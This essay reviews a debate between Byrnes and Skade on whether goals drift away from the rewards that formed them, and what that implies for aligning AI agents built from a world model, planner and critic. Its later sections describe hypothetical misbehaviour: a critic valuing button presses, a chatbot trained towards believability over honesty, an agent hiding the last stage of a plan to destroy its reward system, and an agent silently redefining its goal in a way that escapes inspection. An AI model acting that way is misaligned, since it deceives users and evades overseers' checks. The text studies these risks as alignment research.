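### Can rewards keep a goal from drifting?

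It is harder to say whether a goal can become independent of the rewards that first made it attractive. Skade imagined an extreme case, based on a type of fictional character, in which a person is trained to estimate expected utility before every action and thought. If the training made productive thinking feel good, this person could enjoy working toward any goal. The goal would be stored in their world model as a belief about what they are trying to achieve, and their value function would only keep them working toward it.

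Byrnes objected that Skade was imagining a training period that ends, whereas a brain never stops correcting its values. He gave the example of a woman who has always liked jazz but is now depressed. She puts on some music, gets no pleasure from it, turns it off, and learns that there is no point in playing it in that mood.

An arbitrary goal also cannot become attractive just by being given the name of something valuable. If he declared that "my utility" meant the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, he would have no desire to increase it. Skade then agreed that his example was unrealistic.

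He may have conceded too much, because how quickly reward corrects a value depends on how often the brainstem sends a reward signal. Suppose the thought "I'm carrying out my plan" has a weight of 3, the learning rate is 0.1, and every signal is 0. The weight falls below half its initial value after seven signals, because 3 × 0.9⁷ is about 1.43. Jazz produces a signal within minutes, but if a research programme produced one every five years, the same correction would take 35 years.

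In Byrnes's model, the brainstem copies the learned prediction whenever it isn't correcting it, so the prediction produces no error as long as the thought stays the same. His example is a schoolboy who climbed a tall ladder to cure his fear of heights and stood at the top, terrified, for about a quarter of an hour before the fear suddenly vanished. Byrnes thinks the brainstem kept copying the prediction of danger until an innate circuit overrode it. If a prediction can sustain itself for that long while nothing bad is happening, a belief about a goal decades away could last much longer.

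A goal can also drift more gradually than in the shirt-button example. Someone might value doing good because people she admired praised it, and then argue herself step by step into an unusual view of what doing good requires. At each step she keeps the same concept and values it as much as before, but her beliefs about what counts as doing good change.

Byrnes partly agrees. He acknowledges that cultural norms are somewhat arbitrary. He also thinks that if an admired teacher says something is good, a student may go on believing it long after the course ends. In his account, she persists because it is rewarding to imagine that people she admires would be impressed. But if that reward can support almost any goal a teacher might recommend, it does little to determine which goal she pursues.

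### What would separate the two positions?

Watching what people choose will seldom show which researcher is right, because both expect a person to pick the plan she believes is best and to need some reward to keep going. Their predictions differ when her explicit goal conflicts with her recent rewards.

Researchers could follow people on long projects and look for cases where colleagues and mentors turned against a project although the evidence about its chances had not changed. If immediate approval motivates people, their effort should fall over the following weeks or months. If a stored estimate of the project's worth can motivate them without approval, their effort should stay steady until the evidence changes. Some people might refuse to switch projects but work fewer hours, which would fit Skade's distinction between choosing a goal and being motivated to work on it. The researchers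 would have to ask people beforehand whose opinion they cared about. Otherwise, a defender of the approval theory could explain any persistence by claiming that the person was imagining someone's approval.

Developers could run a cleaner test on an artificial agent, because they can change one part of it at a time. They could train an agent with a world model and a separate critic on long tasks, then change its belief about its goal without altering the critic. The belief would be directing the agent if it competently pursued the new goal, and the critic would be directing it if it stalled or went back to whatever had earned reward before. Developers could then keep rewarding only the old goal and count the corrections needed before the agent returned to it. Neither Byrnes nor Skade reports such a test.

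### What follows for AI

Byrnes divides the problem of aligning such an agent into two parts. Outer alignment means that the reward function rewards what the designers want. Inner alignment means that the learned value function scores plans in line with the reward they eventually bring.

Skade objected that the definition of inner alignment doesn't say enough about situations unlike those in training. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent for good work. The agent might come to value the work, the person's decision to press the button, or the button being pressed. In training these always occur together, so all three value functions predict the reward equally well. Their predictions differ once the agent can press the button itself.

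Byrnes agreed with the substance of this. He expects a learned value function to predict reward fairly accurately in familiar situations but probably not in unfamiliar ones. Skade would rather ask how designers can get learned values to extend to new situations as intended. He thinks some innate machinery makes people's values extend in broadly similar ways, and that an AI of a different design, given the same rewards, probably would not extend its values as people do.

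An innate need for approval could be part of that machinery. If so, an AI without that need would lack something that keeps most people close to what those around them accept. If designers trained such an AI to pursue distant outcomes, it would resemble the single-minded planner that Byrnes considers rare among people.

Skade's later essay, *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn* (2026), treats a separate critic as an advantage for safety because it determines the AI's goals, so designers know where to look for them. That is closer to Byrnes's view than much of what Skade said in the thread. But the essay is an introduction that uses a deliberately simple chatbot, so it doesn't show that he has changed his mind about more reflective systems.

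The essay also explains why correction by reward may not produce good values. People reward the chatbot when its answers seem helpful, harmless and honest, and the critic learns to predict their rewards. The critic might learn to score an answer highly when it matches what the chatbot's world model represents as true, or when it matches what the world model predicts the user will believe.

| Answer | Reward from the user | Prediction if the critic scores honesty | Prediction if the critic scores believability |
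|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the user believes it | High | High | High |
| False, and the user notices | Low | Low | Low |
| False, and the user does not notice | High | Low | High |
| True, but the user thinks it is false | Low | High | Low |

Scoring believability predicts the reward correctly in all four cases, so training would favour it over honesty. The constant correction that Byrnes relies on to keep values close to reward would gradually make this chatbot less honest, so correction makes an AI safer only to the extent that its rewards are right. Byrnes himself thinks the central unsolved danger is an AI whose world model, planner and critic all work as expected, and which then makes and carries out a plan to kill people.

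If an agent's goal is stored as a belief, the goal can change without any change in the critic. In Byrnes's model, the world model learns from whether its predictions come true, so reward doesn't directly correct its beliefs. Suppose the critic gives a high score to "achieving my goals", and the agent believes that its goal is to help its users. The agent then reasons about its past behaviour and concludes that its real goal has always been to get high ratings. It now behaves differently, but the critic's score is the same, so inspecting the critic wouldn't reveal the change. To catch it, designers would have to find the belief and keep checking it.

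A goal expressed in a world model's concepts might at least be easier to interpret. A commenter on Skade's essay points out that a world model has to reflect the structure of the environment, while a critic only has to predict reward. The world model is therefore more likely to develop concepts that people would recognise.

Skade has also considered an agent that plans to earn its rewards faithfully until it can destroy the system that delivers them. A critic that had learned to value button presses should give that plan a low score, because it eventually leads to fewer presses. But a critic can score only what the thought contains, so if the thought generator leaves out the last stage of the plan, the concepts for that stage have zero activity and contribute nothing to the sum.

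Skade began the thread with a version of this worry, that a second planner might develop inside the thought generator and deceive the critic. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely, because designers would build the world model to search for accurate pictures of the world, and that search would be a very inefficient way to produce a complete planning system. His argument is weaker against the agent that revises its belief about its own goal, since that agent uses the planning ability its designers gave it and needs no second planner.

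Today's language models don't fit this account neatly because, as Skade's essay notes, they have no separate world model, actor and critic, and they first learn to reason toward goals from text that people wrote. Designers who want to know what such a model is pursuing can't inspect a separate critic, so they would have to look for both its values and its beliefs about its goals in the same network.
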